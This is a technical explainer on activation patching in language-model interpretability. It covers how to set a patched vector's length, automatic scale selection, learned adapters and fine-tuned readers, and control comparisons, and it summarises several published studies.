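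A patched vector can be too long, because the right output often depends on the layers above the patch changing it. With the prompt "The largest city in x", the model predicts the first token of the answer from the position of x. If the vector for Spain is so long that no layer can change its direction, the model can't predict "Madrid" from that position.

At very high scales, increasing α further has little effect. Going from length 100 to length 200 reduces the angle from 3 degrees to 1.5, so every later layer receives nearly the same direction. For an identity prompt, where the placeholder comes last, this limit is the logit lens, because the final hidden state is almost exactly αh. Setting α = 0 removes the vector, so the position contains only what the layers add to it.

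### How hidden states grow from layer to layer

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of hidden states in GPT2-XL and several other models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, hidden states grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. That doubles their length roughly every 16 layers and makes them almost five times as long over the whole range:

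1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9

Heimersheim and Turner favour an explanation that also comes from normalisation. A layer receives only the normalised state, so it lacks the true length it would need to cancel out old information exactly. Writing new information at a greater length is easier, and makes the old information a smaller part of the total. They found some support for this in the weights. The attention weights that determine the size of the updates grow with depth at about the same rate as the updates. When they gave the MLPs random inputs of a fixed length, the outputs still grew with depth from about layer 30 to layer 43.

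An update of length 5 is therefore realistic at only some depths. An update's length doesn't depend directly on α, but layers near the top write much longer updates than layers near the bottom. Treating updates as being at right angles to the existing state is also a simplification. Heimersheim and Turner calculated that updates unrelated to the state would make it grow much less than they measured, so real updates must point partly in the same direction as the state. Such an update turns the vector less than a right-angled update of the same length would.

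At these growth rates, an unscaled vector patched from layer 41 of GPT2-XL into layer 5 is about five times longer than usual for that layer, so the next layers will hardly change it. A vector patched from layer 5 into layer 41 is only a fifth of the usual length, so a single layer can overwrite much of it. This may be another reason why patching into late layers often fails.

Differences in vector length also complicate comparisons of source layers at a fixed target layer. Chen and colleagues patched unscaled vectors into layer 3 of an 80-layer Llama model and found that accuracy on TextWorld rose with the source layer. If the length of that model's hidden states grew at the same rate as in GPT2-XL, a vector from layer 70 would be about 19 times as long as a typical state at layer 3. The later vectors may have contained more information about the door, or their influence may have persisted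 through more layers because they were longer. Repeating the sweep with all vectors at the same length would distinguish between these explanations.

The growth rate differs between models, so it should be checked before being applied to a new one. Heimersheim and Turner found faster than exponential growth in the smallest GPT-2 models, while in some models from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, the length fell over some layers. The beginning-of-text token follows a different pattern, and the length of its hidden state grows enormously in the first layers. These 2023 measurements don't cover the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models used in most later patching work. A few texts are enough to measure a new model by averaging the length of the hidden states at each layer, leaving out the first few positions.

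### Five ways to set the length

All the usual methods multiply the vector by some α and differ in how they choose it. In the formulas, ‖h‖ is the length of the vector and ‖h̄‖ the length of the hidden state it replaces:

| Method | Scale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | α = 1 | Ghandeharioun and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Norm matching | α = ‖h̄‖ / ‖h‖ | *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which adds the vector instead of replacing the state |
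| Fixed length | α = c / ‖h‖, with the same c for every vector | The embedding-layer variant in the same paper |
| Grid | α = s / ‖h‖, for each s in a list | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
| Choice per vector | α = s / ‖h‖, where s gets the best score for this vector | A grid followed by automatic selection |

Keeping the vector's original length makes most sense when the source and target layers are the same, because the vector then already has a normal length for that layer. SAE feature vectors usually have length 1 only by convention, so keeping that length means little and the researcher has to choose one.

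Norm matching removes the mismatch between layers. If a vector of length 100 replaces a state of length 20, α is 0.2. But the result depends on the placeholder, and a neutral placeholder can be a bad reference. For example, a reserved token that never occurred in training may have an embedding of unusual length. The average length at the target layer is a safer reference. Even a perfect match only gives the vector a typical length, and the model may describe it better at a different length.

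A fixed length is simple, but the best value doesn't transfer between set-ups. In Gemma 2B, with the vector patched in at layer 2, Kharlapenko and colleagues often found the best explanations at scales of about 30 to 50. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* patches vectors of length 1 into the embedding layer, mainly of Llama models, and its entire grid of scales, from 0.1 to 23.3, falls below that range.

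Trying a grid of scales avoids committing to one scale, but with 32 scales and 40 source layers, it produces 1,280 texts to read for a single token. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick the scale automatically.

### Contradictory at low scale, generic at high scale

Kharlapenko and colleagues call the scale a very sensitive setting. They report that the model gives a range of explanations that contradict one another when the scale is too low, and that the explanations become generic when it is too high, such as a definition that would fit any word or phrase.

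They explain the first failure as a signal too weak for the model to detect. This is plausible because little of a short vector is left after a few layers of overwriting, and the model still has to complete a sentence about the meaning of a word.

The cause of the second failure is unsettled. Later layers normalise the vector, so its length can't disrupt them directly. But a very high scale keeps the placeholder's direction fixed, as if the layers above the patch could no longer write to that position.

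A frozen direction might produce vague text for several reasons. The model may need those updates to add associations to the vector before it can describe the vector in later tokens, much as the MLPs complete a split word in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. Layer 15 may also make little use of a direction from layer 6 that the layers in between haven't changed. Or the surrounding prompt may dominate the output when the vector gives the model little usable information. Contamination from the "X" would explain why some high-scale explanations drift towards letters, but not why the vector lost its influence.

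A researcher could narrow this down by keeping the vector at a moderate length and blocking the attention updates at the placeholder in one run and the MLP updates in another. If blocking only the MLP updates made the text generic, the missing associations would be the most likely cause.

### Choosing the scale from signals inside the model

Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to find the best scale for each feature without reading all the explanations. They tested two signals that they could compute at each scale before the model generated any text.

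The first, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the SAE feature and the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 16, near the top of the model. The model begins its answer from that token, so if it has picked up the feature, the hidden state there should point partly in the feature's direction. When self-similarity stays low at every scale, the method often can't explain the feature. But self-similarity keeps rising with scale after the explanations have become generic, so the scale with the highest value is usually too large.

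The second signal is the entropy of the first answer token, a measure of how uncertain the model is about how to begin:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of token t. Entropy tends to rise at high scales, where the explanations lose the feature's meaning. It often has a local minimum at a scale between 30 and 50, which frequently gives the best explanation. The lowest value overall, however, is usually at a lower scale and sometimes at zero, where the patched vector contributes nothing, so low entropy for the first word doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation.

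Self-similarity and entropy are each misleadingly good at some scales, but at those scales the other signal is poor. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore normalised both and took a weighted difference, so that high self-similarity and low entropy give a high score. This composite put the best scale among its top three much more often than either signal did alone. They did not tune the weight much and expect that a method for finding peaks in the curves could do better.

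Two other ideas did not help. Comparing the first-token probabilities with those from an average token embedding behaved much like entropy. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between a run with the feature and a run without it, brought no significant improvement and made the results worse at strong settings.

### How well the automatic choice worked

For the main evaluation, Kharlapenko and colleagues took half of the features from an SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2B. They generated 32 explanations for each at scales from 0 to 200 and dropped those whose maximum self-similarity was low. They then used Llama 70B to judge whether the explanations agreed with the existing auto-interp labels. By this measure, there was agreement for about 51% of the features with all 32 explanations and about 54% with only the top three according to the composite.

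Surprisingly, three explanations score higher than the 32 they come from. If one matching explanation were enough, removing the other 29 could not raise the score. The judge's score probably depended on the whole set, and a long list of wrong and generic explanations may have hidden the right one. In that case, the three-point gain shows that the composite removes more noise than signal, but not how often it finds the best scale.

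Both percentages measure agreement with another imperfect method. The manual check by Kharlapenko and colleagues of 100 disagreements, a random sample from the run with all 32 explanations, also shows how often the composite missed a correct explanation. This is the full result under the two standards:

| Outcome of the manual check | More forgiving | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patched explanation is correct | 33 | 20 |
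| Only the auto-interp label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the correct explanation is not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Neither is correct | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Under the forgiving standard, both methods were correct for 35 (30 plus 5) of the 100 features that the judge had counted as disagreements. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, the methods would truly agree on about two thirds of the features instead of half. This correction is rough because nobody checked the features where the judge had found agreement, and the judge may have been wrong about some of those too.

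The fourth row concerns the choice of scale. It covers cases where the model produced a correct explanation at some scale but the composite left it out. Under the forgiving standard, this happened for 5 of the 68 features with a correct patched explanation, or about 7%. Under the stricter standard, it happened for 10 of 59, or about 17%. When a feature matters, it is therefore worth reading beyond the top three.

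### Failures that the signals miss

Kharlapenko and colleagues also use low self-similarity as a warning that a feature has no good explanation at any scale. This test can give false alarms and miss failures. One feature at layer 12, which they interpret as a reference from "the first" to "the second", has low self-similarity even though the meaning prompt and the repeat prompt both capture part of it. The "Sara" and "trace" feature has high self-similarity even though both prompts fail on it.

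The second kind of mistake is more dangerous. It can happen because high self-similarity shows only that the feature's direction has reached the place where the answer begins, not that the model turns that direction into the right words. Entropy is also limited because it covers only the first token. Many definitions begin with "a", so entropy can be just as low before a wrong definition as before a correct one.

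The threshold also needs recalibrating for each set-up, because average self-similarity differs between layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that explanations are generally successful when self-similarity is above about 0.01. That is smaller than the typical cosine similarity between two random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional hidden states, which is about 0.02 in magnitude. The threshold may work as a rule of thumb for these features, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for another model.

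With the repeat prompt, comparing outputs across scales can show that decoding has failed completely. In that case, most scales produce the usual blank or "repeat", and the few others produce unrelated tokens.

### One feature, three unrelated descriptions

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* prints an example of how much a small change in scale can matter. Feature 41101 comes from an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on a Llama model. Its auto-interp label, which 51 features share, is about the assistant completing a code snippet. With untrained patching and greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, three nearby scales gave these descriptions:

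| Scale | Description | Texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound of earth, sometimes a burial site | 0% |
| 2 | A device or system that detects and reports an event, such as an alarm | 17% |
| 3 | A formal meeting, or an official announcement | 3% |

The last column comes from generation scoring, which tests each description using texts written to fit it. Descriptions about code that runs when an event occurs, such as a mouse click, score between 98% and 100%, so the feature seems to concern that kind of code.

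In hindsight, the description at scale 2 is close, since an alarm also responds to an event. But the text alone doesn't distinguish it from the other two, because all three are grammatical, specific and worded with equal confidence. A researcher who had used only scale 1 would have accepted "small hill" as the description.

The paper states that this example was picked for effect, but it also measures sensitivity to scale over many features. Its histograms group features by how many of six scales produced an accurate description. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, untrained patching produced accurate descriptions at all six scales for fewer features than a learned mapping did.

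The standard for "accurate" is lenient, because a description passes if at least one of ten generated texts produces an activation. A description with a true activation rate of 17%, like the alarm, would pass about 84% of the time, and even the formal announcement would pass about a quarter of the time. So the range of scales that give a description a person would accept is probably narrower than the range in the histograms.

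Still, the example suggests a quick check. If the description changes completely between scales 1, 2 and 3, none of the three versions is very trustworthy. Agreement is informative only in the middle of the range, because at very high scales the model reads almost the same direction each time and the outputs should agree anyway.

### Choosing the scale with an outside test

For SAE features, generation scoring can also choose the scale, since it tests a description against the feature's actual behaviour. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* does this in four steps:

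1. Rescale every vector to length 1.
2. Try a grid of 12 scales on a small sample, with each scale about 1.6 times the one before. Keep the six neighbouring scales that work best for this method and dataset.
3. Generate one description per scale for each new vector, and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Score that description again with a new random seed, and report only the second score.

The fourth step corrects for luck. A description that activates the feature 40% of the time on average may do so in six texts out of ten by chance, and picking the highest of six noisy scores favours such results. Reporting only the best score would show an apparent improvement even if all six descriptions were identical.

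Geometric spacing also makes sense, because the ratio between scales matters more than the difference. Raising the scale from 1 to 2 halves the relative size of every update, while raising it from 20 to 21 reduces it by only about 5%.

A better choice of scale did not make untrained patching reliable. With the best of six descriptions, the average score was 30% for features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and 36% for the Goodfire features. For about half of the Llama Scope features, none of the six descriptions produced any activation. Some of these features may need a scale other than the six tried, but for others the model may be unable to produce a good description at any scale.

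The best scale can also depend on the test. The paper compares generation scoring with detection scoring, where a model uses the description to tell which existing texts activate the feature. Among the features on which the two tests disagreed most, descriptions from the higher scale did better on generation scoring in 17 of 20 cases for each of two trained mappings, because they were more specific. Broader descriptions from lower scales did better on detection scoring. This pattern may not carry over to untrained patching, where low scales tend to produce contradictions instead of broad categories.

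No such test exists for hidden states from ordinary text, because there is no feature whose activation the researcher could check. The closest substitute is to calibrate the scale on same-layer vectors whose content is known.

### Letting another model pick the scale

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, decoded the difference between a model's hidden states before and after finetuning on a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice. They ran both models on unrelated web text, subtracted the original model's hidden states from the finetuned model's, and averaged the differences over 10,000 samples, separately for each of the first five token positions. Patching one of these averages into an identity prompt can reveal the finetuning subject. For a Qwen model finetuned on the financial advice, the top tokens included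 "stocks" and "investments".

A difference between two hidden states has no natural length as a hidden state, so it needs rescaling. Minder and colleagues first measure η, the average length of the finetuned model's hidden states at the same layer. They leave out the first three tokens because these are often abnormally long. They then replace the placeholder's hidden state with

m · η · δ / ‖δ‖

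where δ is the average difference and m is a multiplier. At m = 1 the vector has the usual length for that layer. They try 30 values of m, closely spaced from 0.5 to 2 and then in larger steps up to 200.

For each multiplier, they run three identity prompts with different example words and keep only the tokens that appear in the top 16,384 for all three. They use different words because the example words tended to turn up in the output. GPT-5 mini then compares the lists for ten multipliers at a time and picks the multiplier whose list has the largest set of tokens related in meaning. The winners go into a final round.

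At the upper end of this range, m = 200, the result should be close to a logit lens on the difference, because the placeholder is the last token of the prompt and the layers can barely change a vector that long. This makes the upper end less of an extrapolation than it seems. The search therefore ranges from an ordinary patch to something very like a logit lens, and the grader's scores determine which is used.

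Minder and colleagues repeated the choice with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to see how much it depends on the grader. None of the three graders consistently preferred higher or lower scales, but they often disagreed about individual vectors. The correlations between their choices ranged from 0.46 to 0.65, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.55. Minder and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the vague instruction to find the most coherent set of tokens. They consider the noise acceptable because their later results were clear despite it, and leave a more precise method to future work.

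The kind of finetuning best predicted the chosen scale. Scales were higher for models trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it, and lower for a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on number sequences. So a single multiplier would not have suited every model, even after all the vectors were normalized to the same length.

Judging outputs by their coherence works better for lists of tokens than it would for sentences. With a bad scale, an identity prompt can produce a list of unrelated words, which a grader can recognise as noise, but a meaning prompt still produces a coherent sentence, because the model generates each word to fit the ones before it. A grader looking for coherence would have had no reason to reject the small hill, the alarm or the formal meeting.

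## Learning the mapping instead of setting the scale by hand

Multiplying a vector by α is one of the simplest mapping functions. When the right α is hard to find by hand, training can find it, and can fit a richer function just as easily. Comparing the trained functions shows how much of the trouble with hand-set patching comes from the vector's length, which is useful even to someone who will never train one. For SAE features, a single learned length helps surprisingly little.

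### The adapters and how they learn

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* compares adapters of increasing size. The smallest leaves the vector h unchanged. The next multiplies it by a learned α, and the one after that also adds a learned offset vector b. Larger adapters include a low-rank term UVᵀh, where Vᵀ reduces h to r numbers and U builds a correction from them. With r = 4, this correction is always a combination of four fixed directions. The largest adapter replaces α with a full matrix W, which can turn each direction into any other.

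Each training example pairs a vector with a text that describes it. Some adapters learn from SAE features and their auto-interp labels, and others learn from topic vectors. The researchers made the topic vectors from 49,637 Wikipedia article titles. They ran the model on prompts such as "Tell me about factorials", copied the hidden state from layer 19 at the last position before the reply, and subtracted the average over all topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 17 descriptions per topic.

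In each training step, a vector of length 1 passes through the adapter f and replaces the placeholder's embedding in the meaning prompt. The loss is the average surprisal of the tokens y₁ to y_T of the correct description:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | target prompt with f(h), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training updates the adapter to lower this loss and keeps the language model frozen. For an 8B model, training takes about four to six hours on one A100 GPU. Tests on the Goodfire features showed diminishing returns beyond 20,000 to 30,000 labelled vectors.

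These are the losses for Llama 3.1 8B on vectors held out from training:

| Adapter | f(h) | Trained numbers | Loss, SAE features | Loss, topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale only | αh | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scale plus offset | αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Scale, offset and low-rank term (r = 64) | αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Low-rank term and offset (r = 64) | UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.646 | 1.247 |
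| Full matrix plus offset | Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

### What the offset supplies

For SAE features, the best adapter lowers the loss from 4.834 to 1.619, a drop of 3.215. Learning the scale accounts for 0.291 of this drop (9%), adding the offset for 2.756 (about 86%, though the paper reports roughly 85%), and the low-rank term for the remaining 5%. For topic vectors, the offset accounts for 80% of the drop. On two sets of SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, learning the scale alone lowered the loss by no more than 0.024.

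So even the best common length for all features would barely make their labels more probable. This is consistent with the small hill and alarm examples, where changing the scale changed the whole description, because the best scale differs from feature to feature and a single α applies to all of them.

The size of the offset's share seems odd at first, because b is the same for every feature. With natural logarithms, a loss of 4.543 means that the model gave the label tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1%, and a loss of 1.787 means about 17%.

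Much of what training supplies is format. An untrained model asked for the meaning of a word tends to write a dictionary entry, while auto-interp labels are short phrases such as "numerical values and measurements". Each training label also ends with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker. A model that identified the feature perfectly would still get a high loss if it worded the answer differently.

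Giving the adapter a vector of zeros isolates the offset, since f(0) = b. Adapters still produce fluent descriptions from this input, even though it carries no information. The adapter trained on Goodfire features produces a description of an assistant that lists options or alternatives, the one trained on Llama Scope features produces a description of references to specific locations, and the one trained on topics produces a description of the Russian composer of *Eugene Onegin*.

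In another experiment, the researchers put all the training labels in capitals and then varied the scale s of the input vector:

| Scale s | Descriptions in capitals | Generation scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 41% |
| 2.1 | 80% | 43% |
| 3.4 | 17% | 39% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 25% |

This pattern arises because the adapter returns sαh + b at scale s, which is mostly the offset when s is small and mostly the vector when s is large. For the event-handler feature, this adapter produced a generic description of an assistant at 0.5, "event handling and callbacks" at 1.3 and 2.1, and something about the prepositions "on" and "at" at 5.5. The scale therefore still matters after training, and it now also sets the balance between the vector and a default answer. At very high scales, the adapter comes close to untrained patching.

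A lower loss can mean that the model has learned what labels usually look like, without decoding the vector any better. For example, the adapter with only an offset and a low-rank term of r = 4 reduces each feature to four numbers, which are hardly enough to distinguish thousands of features, yet it reaches a loss of 2.002. The scale-only adapter passes on the feature's whole direction but has a higher loss of 4.543.

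Choosing an adapter by its loss can lead to the wrong choice. On a large set of Gemma 2 9B features, the adapter with a low-rank term had a lower loss than the one with only a scale and an offset (1.879 against 2.008), but it did clearly worse in generation scoring (32.8% against 38.9%).

### SAE labels and topics, with and without training

Generation scoring is a fairer measure here, because a description gets no credit for having the right style. In Llama 3.1 8B, untrained patching scored 36% on the Goodfire features. A scale-plus-offset adapter scored 61.8% on a sample of 1,000 held-out ones. The results for Llama 3.3 70B also include detection scoring, reported as an F1 score with a maximum of 1:

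| Source of the description | Generation scoring | Detection scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with scale, offset and low-rank term | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Adapter with scale and offset | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Auto-interp label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Auto-interp label alone | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Untrained patching | 48.1% | 0.538 |

Every method with more than one candidate got six, and a fresh test scored the winner. (The paper's abstract gives 71% and 63% for the best adapter and the paraphrased labels. Those figures match an earlier version of the scoring, which reported the best of six results directly.)

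The adapters produced better descriptions than the labels they were trained on. An auto-interp label is one noisy attempt to describe one feature, and an adapter fitted to tens of thousands of labels can average out much of the noise, as a regression line does. But on the Gemma 2 9B features, the best adapter only matched the paraphrased labels (38.9% against 39.1%), while untrained patching scored 28.5%.

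Untrained patching looks better in the 70B results than its reputation. With the scale chosen using an outside test, its descriptions score within two points of the auto-interp label in generation scoring, but they are much less useful than the label for recognising existing texts that activate the feature.

For topic vectors, a full-matrix adapter does far better than untrained patching. The researchers turned each generated description into a vector with a text-embedding model and checked whether the right topic was the closest of about 50,000. With one attempt, it was the closest for 82.9% of the adapter's descriptions and 0.04% of those from untrained patching. With the best of six attempts, the figures were 93.7% and 1.3%. For a prompt outside the dataset, "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network", four of the adapter's five descriptions contained "backpropagation",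 a word that the prompt doesn't use.

The 1.3% result doesn't rule out that untrained patching can identify topics. The vector comes from the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply, rather than from the topic's name. The adapter had trained on tens of thousands of vectors from that position. In untrained patching, the model had no such training, and the vectors were scaled from length 1 and written into the embedding layer.

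All the experiments in the paper use those last two settings, so none tests a vector at its original length or a target layer above 0. The untrained baseline might have done better with other settings. The learned α also isn't useful as a hand-set scale elsewhere. It was trained on vectors of length 1 at the embedding layer, together with a particular offset, and the scale that minimises the loss often doesn't give the best generation score.

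### Finding the bridge entity

SAE features and topic vectors each have roughly one meaning, while a hidden state from ordinary text mixes several. To test whether adapters could handle such mixtures, the researchers used two-step questions like those of Biran and colleagues. One begins "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". The answer is Athens, and the bridge entity, Plato, appears in neither the question nor the answer.

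They drew 500 questions from a set of 5,546 that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and whose bridge entity it could name when asked directly. They decoded the hidden states from all 32 layers at 20 token positions, ten times each, and counted the bridge entity as found if any description contained its name.

Untrained patching found it for 282 of the 500 questions (56.4%). A scale-plus-offset adapter trained on topic vectors found it for 455 (91.0%). The adapter failed on only two of the 282 questions where untrained patching succeeded.

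This count is lenient, because each method had 32 × 20 × 10 = 6,400 attempts per question and needed only one hit. A common bridge entity, such as a large country, could easily appear once by chance. How often the name appeared is better evidence. On questions where both methods succeeded, it was in 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions and 0.38% of the untrained ones, or about 270 and 24 times per question.

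Style may still account for some of that elevenfold difference. Topic descriptions often identify a thing through something related to it, as when "the author of Die Lorelei" stands for Heinrich Heine. An adapter that has learned this style may well mention Plato when it describes *The Republic*, whether or not the model had identified Plato in the source run.

An adapter trained on SAE features found the bridge entity for only 66.4% of the questions. It often named the current input token instead, presumably because many SAE features stand for single tokens. The training data, like the target prompt, therefore influence which part of a mixed vector the model describes.

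The researchers also trained linear probes, one per layer, to map hidden states to text embeddings. With ten candidates per position, the probes found 85.6% of the bridge entities across all layers and positions, not far below the adapter and well above untrained patching. At the best single layer, the probe found 67.0% and the adapter 73.0%. So in many of the cases where untrained patching failed, the vectors probably contained the information in a form a linear map could extract.

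### When a full matrix overfits

A full matrix gives the lowest loss on topic vectors but not on SAE features. On SAE features, its training loss fell to 0.64 while its loss on held-out features was 1.743, which means it had memorised much of the training set. Stopping early doesn't solve this, because after a single pass through the data the full matrix already had a higher loss than the low-rank adapter (1.691 against 1.661).

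The likely reason is how many directions the vectors span. More than 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions. Only the part of the matrix that acts on those dimensions makes much difference, so its effective size is about

200 × 4,096 ≈ 0.8 million numbers

instead of 16.8 million. SAE features spread over nearly the whole space. The researchers conjecture that the matrix can then treat the training features almost one by one, like entries in a lookup table.

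The two datasets also differ in the number of labels, with about 17 per topic and one per feature. When the researchers trained with a single label per topic, the loss on held-out topics kept falling throughout training. When they used six labels per SAE feature, the full matrix still overfitted, and its held-out loss began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass. The number of labels is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

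A smaller adapter can also transfer better to a new kind of vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a scale-plus-offset adapter trained only on topics scored 41.1% on Llama Scope features and 49.7% on Goodfire features, while a full-matrix adapter with the same training scored 23.4% and 34.7%.

The paper states that this pattern also holds in Gemma 2 9B, but the evidence there is weak because the two topic-trained adapters scored nearly the same on SAE features (17.1% and 16.5%). Untrained patching scored 28.5%, so an adapter trained on the wrong kind of vector can do worse than no adapter.

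Even when the training data match, the smallest adapter is not always enough. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a scale and an offset retrieved the right topic in 8.3% of cases, a low-rank adapter in 51.3%, and a full matrix in 52.6%. Anyone training an adapter should collect vectors of the kind they want to read, then compare a few adapter sizes on held-out examples.

### One adapter for many layers

On SAE features from Llama, a single adapter for all 32 layers did about as well as a separate adapter for each layer. These scores can only be compared with each other, because they come from a test that takes less compute than those used for the other results. It counts a feature as a success if any of four scales produces one activating text.

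In an experiment with Qwen 2.5 models from 7B to 72B, the researchers pooled topic vectors from the middle half of each model's layers and trained one full matrix per model on them, without any information about the source layer. The adapters worked on all of those layers. To retrieve one topic out of 50,000, the model needs specific information from the vector, and a single matrix can supply it for many layers only if those layers represent topics in compatible ways. The earlier explanation, that the offset acts as a general instruction and produces most of the effect at every layer, therefore seems incomplete. The experiment didn't cover the lowest and highest quarters of the layers, where earlier experiments suggest that representations differ most.

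The choice of source layer still matters with a shared adapter. In three of the Qwen models, the best single layer was 63% to 73% of the way up, but in the 32B model it was layer 24 of 64, or 38%. At their best layers, the 32B model also did worse than the 14B model (32.3% against 39.9%).

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also suggests that a fine-tuned reader, a language model trained to describe the vectors it receives, makes little use of the source layer number in its prompt. When the researchers left the number out, 77.3% of the tokens in the descriptions stayed the same, and when they gave a wrong number, 75.2% did. They checked only 100 prompts and the first ten tokens of each description.

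### Decoding with a different model

Patching a vector into a model whose hidden states have a different size requires a learned mapping. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used one to predict next tokens by patching from smaller models into larger ones of the same family. This worked best near matching layers and in early layers of the larger model. Matching layers probably differ least, so the mapping has less to convert there.

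The high match rates in that experiment measure more than how well one model can read another. If the fitting follows the tuned-lens recipe, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues indicate, it brings the mapped vector close to the larger model's own hidden state for the same text. A perfect mapping would then make the larger model predict its own next token, which the smaller model will often predict too.

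A related problem with the description prompt is that the decoding model may know more about a person than the source model does and need only a hint of the name. Vicuna 13B may have had this advantage when it decoded names from Vicuna 7B. Its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those the 7B model produced from its own vectors, for both popular and rare names. In the Pythia family, the smaller model gave the better descriptions to begin with, and patching into the larger one helped less.

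Newer results suggest that a larger reader isn't an advantage in itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* fine-tuned several models to describe vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. The readers trained on SAE features only. For held-out features, a judge model compared each description with the existing label. For hidden states from ordinary text, another model used the description to predict how strongly each token would match the vector, and the score is the correlation with the real values. Both scores are multiplied by 100:

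| Reader | SAE features (judge) | Hidden states (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned, pre-trained mapping | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned, mapping learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, mapping learned from scratch | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The pre-trained mapping is fitted from the 8B model's hidden states to the 70B model's before fine-tuning starts. On hidden states, it nearly triples the 70B model's score, which shows how much that score depends on putting the vectors into a form the 70B model can use. The 8B model still describes its own vectors better than the 70B model does.

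The last row matters most for anyone patching by hand. Fine-tuning the 8B model adds 36 points on SAE features but only about six on hidden states, where the untrained model does better than the fine-tuned 70B and Qwen models. The judge gives higher scores to descriptions that resemble auto-interp labels, which the fine-tuned models were trained to produce, so its scores exaggerate the gain. The untrained model's scores are also inflated, because they use the best of five descriptions, while the fine-tuned models are scored on one.

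### Where fine-tuned readers receive the vector

Fine-tuned readers differ in which layer receives the vector and how its length is set. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* writes the vector into the embedding layer. It describes no rescaling and adds a learned mapping only when the reader differs from the source model. Its untrained baseline also uses the embedding layer, but multiplies the vector by 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. The researchers found that the first few layers worked about equally well for this baseline, as Kharlapenko and colleagues had reported.

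*Activation Oracles* instead adds the vector to the placeholder's hidden state after the second layer. Its successor, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, combines this with norm matching. The earlier *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the underlying approach of fine-tuning a decoder to answer questions about a patched vector. It fine-tunes the decoder with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to a model's weights.

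None of these settings is a good guide for a frozen model, which can't adapt its weights to them.

Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on what you want to ask. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* compared its adapters with small LoRA readers trained on the same data. The LoRA readers retrieved 81.6% of topics, while the adapter retrieved 82.9%. On the Goodfire features, the readers scored 62.3% and the adapter scored 59.2%. For a single question about meaning, changing the vector therefore worked about as well as changing the model. A fine-tuned reader can also learn to answer many different questions, but its extra parameters give it more capacity to learn plausible answers that don't depend on the vector.

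## How much of the output comes from the vector

When a vector patched into "The largest city in x" decodes to "Madrid", the vector may have contributed very little. The prompt is about a city, so the model will probably name one whatever vector is at the placeholder. The model has also learned which cities are large, and a researcher who tries 40 target layers has 40 chances to get the right one. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher has to change one part of the procedure and keep the rest the same.

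### What to patch in for comparison

The simplest control is to run the target prompt without a patch. Three others put something else in the placeholder at the same layer:

| What goes into the placeholder | What a similar output would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the original token stays | The prompt and the placeholder produced the text |
| A vector of zeros | The prompt produced the text without help from the patched vector |
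| A random vector of the same length | The model responds this way to any unfamiliar vector |
| A hidden state from an unrelated text | The text does not depend on what this particular vector encodes |

A random vector is a weak control because random directions never occur in the model's normal use. Given one, the model may output nonsense, while almost any real hidden state would make it name a plausible city. The fairest comparison is a hidden state from an unrelated text, taken from the same layer and the same kind of position.

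Researchers who decode many vectors with one prompt already have this control. Suppose they decode vectors for ten countries. They can count how often "Madrid" appears in the outputs for Spain and in the outputs for the other nine. If it appears in 60% of the outputs for Spain and 5% of the others, the 5% is an estimate of how often the model produces the name by chance. If it appears in 30% of both, the vector for Spain made no difference.

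A zero vector is most useful for testing a learned adapter, because it produces the adapter's default answer. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, the topic adapter for Qwen 2.5 7B turned a zero vector into a description of a 1960s British psychedelic rock band, and the 14B adapter described the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. Both answers are specific enough to be mistaken for successful decodings, so anyone using such an adapter should know its defaults before reading real outputs.

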